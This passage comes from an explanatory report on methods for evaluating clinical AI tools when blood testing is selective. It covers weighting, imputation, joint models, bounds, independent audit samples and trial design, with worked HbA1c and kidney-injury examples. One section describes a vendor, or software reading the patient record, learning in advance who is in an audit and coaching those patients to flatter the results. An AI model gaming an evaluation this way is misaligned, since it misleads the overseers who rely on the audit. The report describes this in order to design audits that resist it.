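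In *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting*, Tompkins, Dubin and Wallace (2024) first estimate γ with a Cox model, a standard method for the timing of events, and then use the weights in an ordinary regression on the test results. Their preferred weights make the estimates less variable by replacing the 1 in the numerator with exp(δ · Xᵢ(t)), where X contains the variables already in that regression and δ measures how they alone affect testing.

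They list five assumptions. Given the recorded facts, the timing of a test must not depend on the value it would show. Patients must not leave follow-up for reasons connected to the outcome. The two models must not share parameters, and the intensity model must have the right form. Finally, the analyst must know Z for every patient at every moment, even when nobody is testing them. Most records don't meet this last condition, but records from an AI tool that recalculates and saves a score for every inpatient each hour would come close.

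The correction depends heavily on which facts are included in Z. Tompkins and colleagues simulated studies of 100 patients in which a treatment had a true effect of 0.5. Without weights, the average estimate was 0.38 too high. With all three relevant variables in the intensity model, the error fell to 0.04. Leaving out one variable that affected both testing and the outcome raised it to 0.11, and leaving out the main confounder raised it to 0.32. Adding variables that affected only testing or only the outcome did almost no harm, so they advise including anything that might affect both. A tool's risk score is an obvious candidate because it prompts tests and predicts results.

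The assumption about leaving follow-up is hard to meet in hospitals, because patients go home when they recover. In the same simulations, when people dropped out for reasons linked to the outcome, a method that weighted for both testing and treatment gave biased estimates, sometimes worse than those with no weighting. Adding weights for dropout did not fully solve the problem and usually made the estimates more variable. In a real analysis of malaria in 287 Ugandan children, the researchers avoided most of the dropout problem by ending everyone's follow-up at six months, before many had left. A hospital could similarly compare only the first few days of each stay, when nearly everyone is still there.

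Extreme weights were less of a concern. Tompkins and colleagues found that trimming helped when the extreme weights came from how patients were assigned to treatment, but not when they came from irregular testing. Trimming at the 95th percentile did little harm in either case.

Intensity weighting corrects an average of creatinine values but not an AKI rate, because it can't recover peaks that nobody measured. An analyst could instead weight each whole stay based on its chance of having enough tests to show AKI. The study of Chinese hospitals estimated how many cases sparse testing would miss.

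### Filling in missing results

Multiple imputation replaces each missing result with plausible values. The analyst builds a model of HbA1c from the tested patients, draws a value for every untested patient from the range the model predicts, and calculates the clinic's rate. The analyst repeats this perhaps 20 times and averages the rates. The spread of the rates shows how much uncertainty the missing results add to the uncertainty from ordinary chance.

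Under Tool A, 40 high-risk and 300 low-risk patients have no result. A model that uses only risk group would estimate that about 14 of the high-risk patients and 30 of the low-risk patients are above 9%. Adding the 156 known cases gives 200, or 20%.

The random draws are essential. If the average HbA1c in both groups is below 9% and the analyst instead gives every untested patient their group's average, no untested patient will be above the threshold. The rate would come out at 15.6%, as though all of them were well controlled. Similarly, an analyst who draws a straight line between two normal creatinine results assumes there was no peak between them.

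Imputation needs the same assumption as inverse probability weighting. If poorly controlled low-risk patients avoid tests as before, only 5% of the tested low-risk patients have an HbA1c above 9%. Imputation then assigns 15 cases to the 300 untested low-risk patients, and the clinic's estimate is again 17%. But imputation can make better use of earlier HbA1c results or home glucose readings, which may predict the missing value closely.

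Imputation also makes it harder to notice when there are too few results. If only six low-risk patients have a result, an analyst using weighting can see the problem at once because the weights are enormous. An imputation model that uses results from high-risk patients could still produce a precise-looking answer. With either method, the analyst should therefore report how many tested patients resemble the untested ones.

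### Modelling visits, orders and values together

Joint models try to handle influences that nobody recorded. They assume that each patient has a hidden trait, such as frailty, that affects both how often the patient has tests and what the tests show. Statisticians call this a shared random effect. Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed effects models for healthcare longitudinal data with an informative visiting process*, use a version with two linked equations. In simplified form:

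visit rate = baseline rate × exp(recorded factors + u)

test value = recorded factors + γu + v + error

The hidden trait is u, and v is a patient-specific effect on the test value that is unrelated to visits. The coefficient γ measures the link between the equations. If γ is zero, the timing of visits contains no further information about the results. If patients who visit unusually often also have unusually high values, the model estimates a positive γ and accounts for it when describing patients who seldom visit.

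Gasparini and colleagues compared this model with four others on simulated groups of 200 patients. The joint model had little or no bias when the data followed its assumptions. An ordinary mixed model, which lets patients differ from one another but ignores the timing of visits, came next, ahead of inverse intensity weighting overall. Adjusting for each patient's total number of visits performed worst.

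The researchers then applied all five methods to 239,468 estimates of kidney function from 36,527 people in the English county of Northamptonshire. The weighted method found a difference between men and women about seven times as large as the other methods did, and only its estimate was statistically significant. The researchers did not think the gap mattered clinically, but a hospital might well have to choose between methods that disagree this much.

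These models wrongly treat every visit as though it produced a test. In Du, Shi and Mukherjee's *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes* (2025), 90.5% of 26,442 patients in a Michigan research programme had at least one visit during the study period, but only 40.8% had a glucose result. The paper's model, EHRJoint, adds a third equation for whether a clinician orders the test at a visit.

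EHRJoint lets unrecorded traits affect visits but assumes that recorded facts explain the orders. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues published GIVEHR, which lets one hidden trait affect visits, orders and values. It works in three stages:

1. It estimates each patient's hidden trait from how often the patient visits, compared with similar patients.
2. It estimates how the trait and the recorded facts affect the chance of a test at each visit.
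3. It uses both estimates to correct the analysis of the test values.

Yang and colleagues compared GIVEHR with 20 existing methods on simulated groups of 1,000 patients, where the true effect of interest was −0.5. The table gives the average error of four methods in three of their scenarios.

| What drives visits and tests | Ordinary mixed model | Multiple imputation, then correction for visits | EHRJoint | GIVEHR |
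|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts explain both | 0.005 | 0.295 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| An unrecorded trait affects both | 0.186 | 0.261 | 0.322 | 0.001 |
| The last result affects visits; recorded facts explain tests | 1.066 | 0.548 | 0.718 | 0.334 |

GIVEHR tied with EHRJoint in the first scenario and did best in the other two, but its developers designed the comparison, and the second scenario suits its assumptions about testing. The last row may be the closest to hospital practice, where an abnormal result often leads to a recheck. For a true effect of −0.5 in that row, GIVEHR's average estimate would be about −0.17, while the ordinary mixed model's would be about +0.57, which has the wrong sign. Yang's team has a version that allows earlier testing to affect later orders, but it needs much more computing.

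An analysis of how HbA1c varies with neighbourhood income in the All of Us data shows how much the choice of method can matter with real patients. In the group analysed, only 23.6% of people with an outpatient visit had an HbA1c result. Each standard deviation increase in neighbourhood income was associated with HbA1c that was about 11% lower in an ordinary mixed model, about 15% lower in EHRJoint and about 22% lower in GIVEHR.

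A 22% difference is the gap between an HbA1c of 7.0% and one of about 5.4%, which seems very large for one step in neighbourhood income. GIVEHR's estimate may reflect a real difference that selective testing had hidden, or the method's assumptions may have exaggerated the difference. It is impossible to tell which without results from the untested people.

An AI tool adds a difficulty that was absent from these studies. Before the tool is introduced, doctors may order more tests for frail patients because they worry about them. Afterwards, the software may prompt the same tests for everyone, which weakens the link between frailty and testing. An analyst who fits one joint model to the years before and after the change will get an estimate of the link that is wrong for both. The model should at least allow the link to change on the day the tool starts.

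### Why a minimum number of tests adds bias

Requiring a minimum number of results per patient selects different kinds of patients before and after the tool arrives, because the number of tests a patient has depends on both the patient's health and the tool.

Suppose the diabetes clinic includes only patients with at least two HbA1c results in the year. Before it installs a reminder tool, 200 of the 400 high-risk patients and 60 of the 600 low-risk patients qualify. The tool then leads many more low-risk patients to return, and 300 of the 600 qualify.

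| | High-risk patients included | Low-risk patients included | Above 9% among those included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 200 | 60 | 76 of 260 (29.2%) |
| After the tool | 200 | 300 | 100 of 500 (20.0%) |

The rate of poor control appears to fall by nine percentage points, although nobody's glucose has changed. The second figure happens to equal the true rate because half of each group now qualifies, but the comparison is still wrong.

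Fu (2023), in *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*, gives a general rule that prevents this mistake. A study should decide who is eligible using only information from before follow-up starts, as a randomised trial does. A trial could not enrol only patients who would later have three kidney tests. Fu recommends comparing the number of tests in the two groups to check for uneven detection, but warns against using that number to choose patients.

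Adjusting for total visits may have worked poorly in the simulations for a similar reason. Gasparini and colleagues point out that the total includes visits that happen after a patient's early tests. An analyst can safely use the number of tests a patient had in the year before the tool arrived.

### Randomised prompts and selection models

If test ordering depends on unrecorded facts, randomizing some of the prompts can help reveal them. Suppose the clinic randomly splits its 600 low-risk patients in half and gives doctors testing prompts for only one half. Each half contains 30 patients above 9%.

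| Half of the low-risk group | Tested | Above 9% among the tested |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 120 of 300 | 6 (5.0%) |
| Prompt | 240 of 300 | 18 (7.5%) |

The patients were split at random, so the true rates in the two halves should be about the same. If results were missing at random within the low-risk group, the rates among tested patients should match too. In a group large enough to rule out chance, a gap like this one shows that the patients who are harder to test have worse glucose control.

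The prompt led to 120 extra tests, which found 12 extra cases. Patients who have a test only when prompted are therefore above 9% about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for those who have one anyway. A selection model uses this difference to estimate the rate among the 60 patients in the prompted half who still have no result. The best-known version, named after the economist James Heckman, has one equation for testing and one for the outcome:

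a test happens if a + b × prompt + e is above zero

HbA1c = m + v

Here e stands for unrecorded influences on testing and v for unrecorded influences on HbA1c. The model estimates how closely e and v are related. The prompt appears only in the first equation, so it is an instrument, something that changes who has a test but has no other effect on the result.

The estimate still depends on how the model extrapolates to the last 60 patients. If they resemble those who needed a prompt, 10% of them are above 9%, and the rate for the whole half is 8.0%. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line as patients become harder to test, the rate for the half is about 8.8%. If it doubles again to 20% among the last 60, the rate for the half is 10.0%, which is the true figure. The usual selection model extrapolates by assuming that e and v follow a joint bell curve, an assumption that the tested patients'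 results can only partly support.

A prompt is also not a valid instrument if it affects health directly. A text message about an HbA1c test might remind someone to take their tablets, but that would barely change the result if blood is drawn within days. An alert about kidney risk is a much worse instrument, because a doctor who sees it may stop a harmful drug as well as order a creatinine test. The UCLA pop-up for repeat HbA1c orders is more promising, because it was shown to the doctors of randomly selected patients and its main purpose was to prevent a test.

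### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Weighting relies on the assumption that untested patients are above 9% as often as tested patients in the same risk group. The clinic can instead try a range of ratios between these two frequencies and recalculate Tool A's rate for each.

| How often untested patients are above 9%, relative to tested patients in the same risk group | Estimated rate |
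|---|---|
| Half as often | 17.8% |
| Equally often | 20.0% |
| 1.5 times as often | 22.2% |
| Twice as often | 24.4% |

Doctors who know the patients can then say which rows they find believable. They should consider who misses tests and why, because the plausible range can be wide. In the example where low-risk patients with poor control avoided tests, untested low-risk patients were three times as likely as tested ones to be above 9%.

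The same approach can test a claim that a tool worked. In the earlier example where Tool A brought 20 patients under control, weighting correctly shows the rate falling from 20% to 18%. If untested patients were about 1.5 times as likely as tested ones to be above 9% after the tool arrived, the true rate would still be 20%. But if the same ratio applied in both years, the rate would have improved whatever the ratio was. The clinic therefore needs to find out whether the tool changed which patients go untested, and its log may help.

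In a harsher test, Jethani and colleagues increased the weight of every patient their network had classified wrongly and reduced the weight of every patient it had classified correctly. The network lost its advantage over the simpler methods only when they multiplied the weights of the misclassified patients by 1.25 and those of the correctly classified patients by 0.8. Leaving age out of the weights, or not weighting at all, changed the results far less, so they judged a weighting error of that size implausible.

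Their argument is somewhat convincing, because the errors in the weights would have to coincide with the network's mistakes. Still, a factor of 1.25 is not a large margin. In the clinic example with the 25% testing rate, the weight for poorly controlled low-risk patients was two when it should have been four. Leaving out age also measures only the effect of a recorded fact, and an unrecorded one could matter more.

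### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds require no assumptions about the untested patients. The clinic knows that 156 patients under Tool A are above 9%. If none of the 340 untested patients is above 9%, the rate is 156 in 1,000, or 15.6%. If all of them are, the rate is 496 in 1,000, or 49.6%. The true rate must lie between the two.

| Testing pattern | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
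|---|---|---|
| 70% of each group | 14.0% | 44.0% |
| Tool A | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| Tool B | 12.4% | 38.4% |

The clinic's CMS122 score counts untested patients as having poor control, so an official score of 49.6% is best read as an upper limit on the rate of poor control.

The bounds are too wide to rank the tools or to show whether either one helped. The true rate under Tool A could be as much as 28.4 points lower or 35.6 points higher than under even testing. The bounds for AKI are wider still, because a patient's creatinine could have peaked between tests even if it was measured several times.

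Modest assumptions can narrow the range. If untested patients are no more likely to be above 9% than tested high-risk patients, at most 35% of them are above 9%, and the upper limit for Tool A falls from 49.6% to 27.5%. If they are also no more likely to be above 9% than tested patients in their own risk group, the limit falls to 20.0%. A doctor can dispute either assumption in clinical terms more easily than the hidden trait in a joint model.

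Without such assumptions, the gap between the limits always equals the share of patients who have no result. For Tool A, the gap is 34 points. To reduce it to five points, the clinic would have to test 290 of the 340 untested patients.

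## Testing that the AI tool does not control

If the clinic can accept a small risk of error, it can test an audit sample instead of 290 more patients. An audit sample is a group of patients whom someone other than the AI tool or its operator picks at random for testing. Because the choice is random, these patients should resemble the untested patients as a whole, even in characteristics that nobody recorded, so their results should be similar too.

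Suppose the clinic's laboratory picks 100 of the 340 patients who have no result under Tool A, and all 100 have blood taken. About 13 of them will be above 9%. The clinic then combines a count of the cases it already knows about with a projection for everyone else:

overall rate = (known cases + untested patients × share above 9% in the audit) ÷ all patients

= (156 + 340 × 0.13) ÷ 1,000 = 20.0%

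The 95% interval runs from about 18% to 22%. Only the projection adds sampling error, because the clinic has counted the 156 known cases in full. With U untested patients out of N, and n of them in the audit with a share p above 9%, the margin is:

1.96 × (U ÷ N) × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n × (1 − n ÷ U)]

If the clinic had ignored Tool A's results and tested 100 people picked from all 1,000, the margin would have been about 7 points instead of 2. Matching the audit's margin this way would have taken about 630 tests. Tool A's results are a biased sample of the clinic's patients, but they give the answer for the 660 patients who have them.

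The audit also works where weighting failed. In the earlier example where poorly controlled low-risk patients avoided blood tests, the rate among tested patients was 21.4%, and weighting gave 17%. An audit of 100 untested patients would find about 17 with results above 9%, which corrects the estimate to 20%.

Statisticians call this double sampling. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) develops the method for health records in which the outcome is missing for reasons related to the outcome itself, and suggests filling the gaps with phone interviews, surveys or manual chart review. A phone call can't measure HbA1c, but a chart review might find a result in a letter from another clinic. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* uses the method to estimate deaths among people who had stopped attending a large HIV programme in western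 Kenya. The programme routinely recorded how to find each patient, which any clinic planning an audit could also do.

### Refusals and advance notice

Patients chosen at random for an audit can refuse to give blood, and those who avoid routine tests may well do so. Suppose 20 of the 100 refuse and 10 of the other 80 have results above 9%. Between 10% and 30% of the full sample is then above 9%, depending on what the results of those who refused would have been, so the estimate could be from 19.0% to 25.8%. Allowing for chance as well widens this range to about 17% to 28%.

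*The Evidence Project risk of bias tool*, a checklist for judging studies, cites a rule of thumb that losing under 5% of participants causes little bias and losing over 20% seriously threatens validity. The clinic can be more precise, because each refusal adds about a third of a percentage point to the range. Five refusals add 1.7 points and 20 add 6.8. If that is too much, the clinic could pick half of the refusers at random and try harder to include them, for example by offering a home visit.

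The tool and its operator must not know in advance who is in the sample. Suppose the company that runs Tool A learns the 100 names three months early and coaches only those patients, so that the number of them above 9% falls from 13 to 5. The audit then gives a rate of 17.3%, although the true rate is 19.2%, because each audited patient stands for 3.4 people and the eight real improvements are counted as 27.

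If the clinic enters the audit orders in the patient record weeks ahead, software that reads the record may start reminding those patients about their diet or tablets, even if nobody intends to cheat. The laboratory should therefore draw the names from the clinic's own list of people with diabetes, not from a list that the tool maintains, and place the orders at the last moment. A few days' notice has little effect on HbA1c but matters more for creatinine, which can change within a day or two.

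### Fixed schedules

A single extra test can't show AKI, so the hospital needs several, at times the tool does not choose, such as every morning for the first week of a stay. For HbA1c, a clinic could test each patient in their birth month. Doctors would still order other tests when a patient needed them, but the analyst would leave those results out of the comparison.

A fixed schedule can miss some cases and still be useful for judging a tool, provided it misses the same sorts of cases with the tool as without it. For example, tests on days 2, 4 and 6 would show stage 2 AKI in the invented man whose creatinine peaked on day 4, but tests on days 1, 3 and 5 would show only stage 1.

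Daily creatinine testing is already routine in many intensive care units, but on ordinary wards it would require many more blood draws, often from stable patients, and would counteract tools like SmartAlert that are meant to reduce testing. A hospital could limit the burden by randomly selecting some stays at admission and applying the daily schedule only to those.

Suppose routine testing finds acute kidney injury in 90 of 1,000 stays, or 9.0%. In 200 randomly chosen stays, staff add tests as needed so that each patient has one a day, and the added tests reveal 8 cases that routine testing missed. Those 8 cases are 4.0% of the 200 stays, so the estimated total rate is 13.0%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

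This calculation works only if doctors order their usual tests for the 200 patients. They may order fewer, because a doctor who knows that a creatinine result is coming tomorrow has no reason to order the test. Hiding the results from doctors would prevent this but would be hard to defend. If ordering changes, the hospital can use only the total rate in the 200 stays, and the margin grows to about 4.2 points. The extra results may also lead doctors to stop harmful drugs sooner, so the audited patients could be healthier than the rest.

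### Leftover blood

Laboratories can run some of the missing tests on blood that has already been drawn. They measure HbA1c in whole blood, usually from a tube containing EDTA, which prevents clotting. A blood count uses the same kind of tube, so the blood left over from one can be used to measure HbA1c. It generally keeps for about a week in a refrigerator and for a year or more at −70°C.

A creatinine test needs serum or plasma, the liquid left after the cells are removed, and a tube drawn for liver tests often has some left over. Creatinine remains stable for about a week in a refrigerated sample, or for months in a frozen one, if staff promptly separate the liquid from the cells. The exact limits depend on the method, so the laboratory should check them. An ordinary glucose test is a poor candidate for leftover samples because the glucose level falls while the sample stands.

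If staff had drawn the hypothetical patient's blood for liver tests on his fourth day but nobody had ordered creatinine, measuring creatinine in the leftover serum would still show the peak of 1.9 mg/dL. To use leftover serum in a comparison, the hospital has to start saving specimens before it installs the tool, because laboratories commonly discard them within days.

Whether testing leftover specimens requires consent depends on the country and the purpose. In the United States, federal rules for research on people generally don't cover leftover specimens if the researchers cannot identify the patients. Researchers who can identify them need consent or a waiver from an ethics board. The Human Tissue Act, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, allows clinical audit on material from living patients without their consent. An audit usually has to link each result to a risk group,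 so somebody outside the research team should hold the key to the patients' identities.

Removing names makes it harder to tell patients about results they ought to know, such as an HbA1c of 12% in someone nobody had thought to test. Before it starts, a hospital should decide whether it will trace such patients, and should tell the ethics board what it decided. Tracing them is probably right for HbA1c, since the result will still matter weeks later. A creatinine peak from a stay that ended last month is less likely to change the patient's care.

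Testing leftover blood gives no result for patients who had no blood drawn. Suppose that 150 of Tool A's 340 untested patients had a blood count during the year, and their leftover blood shows 24 of them above 9%. The clinic now knows of 180 patients above 9%, but another 190 still have no result, so the rate could be anywhere from 18% to 37%. People who have blood counts tend to be sicker, so it would be a mistake to assume that the other 190 are like them. US health officials faced the same limitation in 2020 when they tested leftover blood from commercial laboratories for coronavirus antibodies, because the results left out people who had stayed away from doctors.

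Combining the two methods works well here. If the clinic draws fresh blood from a random 60 of the remaining 190, its margin is about 1.2 points, which is better than the original audit achieved with 100 fresh draws.

An AI tool can also affect which leftover specimens exist. A hospital that uses SmartAlert runs fewer blood counts on stable patients, so it has fewer spare EDTA tubes from them. Leftover specimens are independent of the tool only if it does not influence any of the orders that produce them.

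### How many extra tests are worth paying for

The number of patients to audit depends on the decision the audit will inform. An audit that measures this year's rate well may be much too small to show a change from last year. In the earlier example, Tool A brought 20 patients under control and the true rate fell from 20% to 18%. The table shows the margins if the clinic audits the same number of untested patients each year and none refuse.

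| Untested patients audited each year | Margin on one year's rate | Margin on the change between years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 200 | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |

With 100 patients a year, the clinic would see a fall of about 2.0 points, give or take 2.7, so it could not rule out that the rate had stayed the same. It would need closer to 200 patients a year to do that. Fifty patients in a single year would probably be enough if the clinic only wanted to confirm that its rate was below 25%.

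Reaching patients and persuading them to come in will probably cost more than the assay. If the total cost is $50 per patient, auditing 200 patients a year costs $10,000. That is a lot for one clinic but little compared with the cost of a software contract for a hospital group, and a payer could reasonably ask the vendor to pay for an audit run by someone else.

Besides providing a statistic, an audit of 100 patients finds about 13 who need better treatment. It also lowers the clinic's official CMS122 score from 49.6% to 40.9%, because 87 patients who counted as failures now pass. That improvement comes only from testing, so the clinic should keep audit results out of any before-and-after comparison of its official scores.

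The physical burden on outpatients is one tube of blood. Repeated draws are harder on inpatients, who may lose sleep. Those who are already ill may also lose enough blood to worsen anaemia. That is a good reason to use leftover blood first and to put only a sample of hospital stays on a daily schedule.

### Why randomised trials need equal testing

Randomly assigning patients or wards to an AI tool makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, but it does not equalise testing afterwards. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 patients like the clinic's to Tool A and another 1,000 to ordinary care, where doctors test 70% of each risk group. Even if the tool has no effect on anyone's glucose, the rates among tested patients will be about 23.6% with Tool A and 20.0% with ordinary care. The researchers could correctly conclude that the tool had changed who was tested, but they might report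 that it had made diabetes worse. A larger trial would not correct this mistake and would make them more confident in it.

Trial staff have to add the same measurement in both groups. The simplest way is to order an HbA1c for every participant at 12 months and use only that result. If this costs too much, they can test an audit sample of the same design in each group. Laboratory staff should not know which group a specimen comes from. The researchers should publish the number of tests in each group and how many patients had none.

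Assigning whole wards to the tool raises the same problem, and doctors who work on wards with and without it may also carry new testing habits between them. The hospital could schedule daily creatinine tests for a random sample of stays on every ward.

Cancer researchers have looked for ways to avoid unequal sampling. *More efficient, smaller multicancer screening trials* considers designs in which researchers collect blood from everyone before assigning people to groups, so the assignment cannot affect who gives a sample. If screening is repeated, some people will drop out. Dropout should be about equal across groups if participants don't know their group, but people who know they are in the control group may give fewer samples.

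The paper offers a simple correction for missing samples. Suppose 50 people in the control group later develop cancer, 40 of them have a stored sample, and 20 of those samples test positive. The analyst assumes that half of the 10 missing samples would also have been positive and counts 25 in total. This works only if, among people who would test positive, having a sample is unrelated to later outcomes. A hospital can rarely hide an AI tool's alerts from the doctors who act on them, so it should expect unequal sampling after the first specimen and plan for scheduled tests.

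### The ACCESS control group

Medicare's ACCESS programme will have a national randomised comparison. In the first year, CMS assigns about 10% of people to a control group when an organisation checks their eligibility. They cannot join for 12 months but keep all their usual Medicare benefits. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a separate control group for each track. CMS may change the 10% share or drop the control group in later years, but its *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians* page still described the group in late October 2026.

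Rebernik (2026), in *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to Launch Landmark ACCESS Program*, reports two doubts about the design. Robert Longyear, a health policy consultant, points out that people who sign up may be more comfortable with health apps or more active in looking after themselves. This limits how far the results apply to other patients, but it shouldn't bias the comparison, because CMS randomises only people who have tried to join. Robert Trestman, a psychiatrist, worries that there may be too little data on any one technology because the programme includes so many. That objection is harder to answer, because the control group can show whether ACCESS as a whole improves health, but probably not whether one company's AI tool does.

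CMS has not said publicly how it will measure the control group's HbA1c. Its *Request for Applications* says the evaluation will use Medicare claims, surveys and "other data sources". CMS's *Beneficiary Notices*, which gives organisations wording to show patients, adds that CMS may get health information from health information exchanges, the networks that hospitals and clinics use to share records.

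Neither source guarantees a result for everyone. Fu notes that claims databases often record that a test took place but not the result. An exchange can supply results, but only for people whose doctors ordered the test. The payment rules give organisations in ACCESS a reason to test their own patients, but no published rule requires any test for the control group. If CMS simply compared the results it had, it would be comparing nearly everyone who stayed in the programme with only the controls who happened to have been tested.

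Claims would at least let CMS count tests in the two groups, though even the counts could be uneven. Organisations in ACCESS may not bill Medicare separately for services to their enrolled patients, so a test run on an organisation's own bedside device might produce no claim.

The order of enrolment can also bias the comparison. According to the *Request for Applications*, an organisation checks eligibility with CMS first and confirms the patient's diagnosis afterwards. The control group may therefore include some people without diabetes, while the organisation would have turned similar people away from the programme. CMS can avoid this bias by comparing everyone it randomised, including those who never enrolled, or by using earlier claims to apply the same definition of diabetes to both groups.

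An audit would fill the gap in the laboratory results. CMS could invite 300 randomly chosen people from each group to have an HbA1c test at an independent laboratory 12 months after assignment. If everyone attends and HbA1c has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, this would measure the difference between the two groups' averages to within about 0.2 points. CMS may already be planning a similar audit. The result could affect more than one year's payments, because the government can consider expanding ACCESS if the evaluation shows that it improves quality without raising costs, or cuts costs without harming quality.

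### Death, dialysis and emergency admissions

Some outcomes are recorded whether or not anyone orders a blood test. Fu describes researchers who compared two kinds of blood pressure drug in people with advanced kidney disease. They identified deaths from Sweden's death registry and dialysis or transplants from its renal registry. Medicare could follow both ACCESS groups in much the same way.

The main drawback of these outcomes is that they are rare. The table shows how many patients a trial would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in each outcome at the usual 5% significance level. The outcome rates are invented.

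| Outcome | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission | 15% | 12% | 2,000 |
| AKI, with equal testing | 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| Death | 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 |
| Dialysis | 0.5% | 0.4% | 70,200 |

Few hospitals could run a trial large enough to use dialysis as its outcome. For most, it would be cheaper to equalise creatinine testing and measure acute kidney injury properly. Researchers sometimes get more events by combining death, dialysis and lasting loss of kidney function into a single outcome, but detecting lasting loss of kidney function also depends on who has a creatinine test.

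Delay is another problem, especially in diabetes, where kidney failure and other complications can take many years to develop. A vendor may replace its software several times before a trial can show whether the first version prevented these complications.

Doctors also decide when dialysis begins, often after seeing creatinine results. The IDEAL trial, which Fu cites, randomly assigned patients with advanced kidney disease to start dialysis early or late and found no clear difference (hazard ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.30). Doctors can evidently start dialysis much earlier or later without much effect on how patients fare. An AI tool that drew attention to rising creatinine could therefore lead to more patients starting dialysis during a two-year study, even if no one's kidney function were worse.

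The start date for follow-up matters just as much. If a tool finds kidney disease a year sooner, patients will live a year longer after diagnosis even if they die on the same day they would have without it. Fu shows how large such errors can be. Observational studies that started follow-up at the wrong point found a hazard ratio of about 1.5 for early dialysis, whereas an analysis that started it correctly found 0.96, close to IDEAL's result. An evaluator should start follow-up on the day a patient was assigned to the tool or first became eligible for it, never on the day of the first abnormal test.

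Deaths are the hardest of these outcomes for a tool to distort, if the evaluator counts deaths from any cause and in any place. A count of deaths from AKI would depend on who had been tested for it, and a count of deaths in hospital would fall if patients went home sooner.

Emergency admissions are common enough for a single hospital to use as an outcome measure, but a tool can change them directly. An alert about a high creatinine result may lead a doctor to send a patient to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, and the extra admission could be good care. Counting admissions for any reason avoids relying on diagnoses that depend on testing, but it doesn't remove this effect. The evaluator would have to check how ill patients were on arrival and whether an alert had led to their admission.
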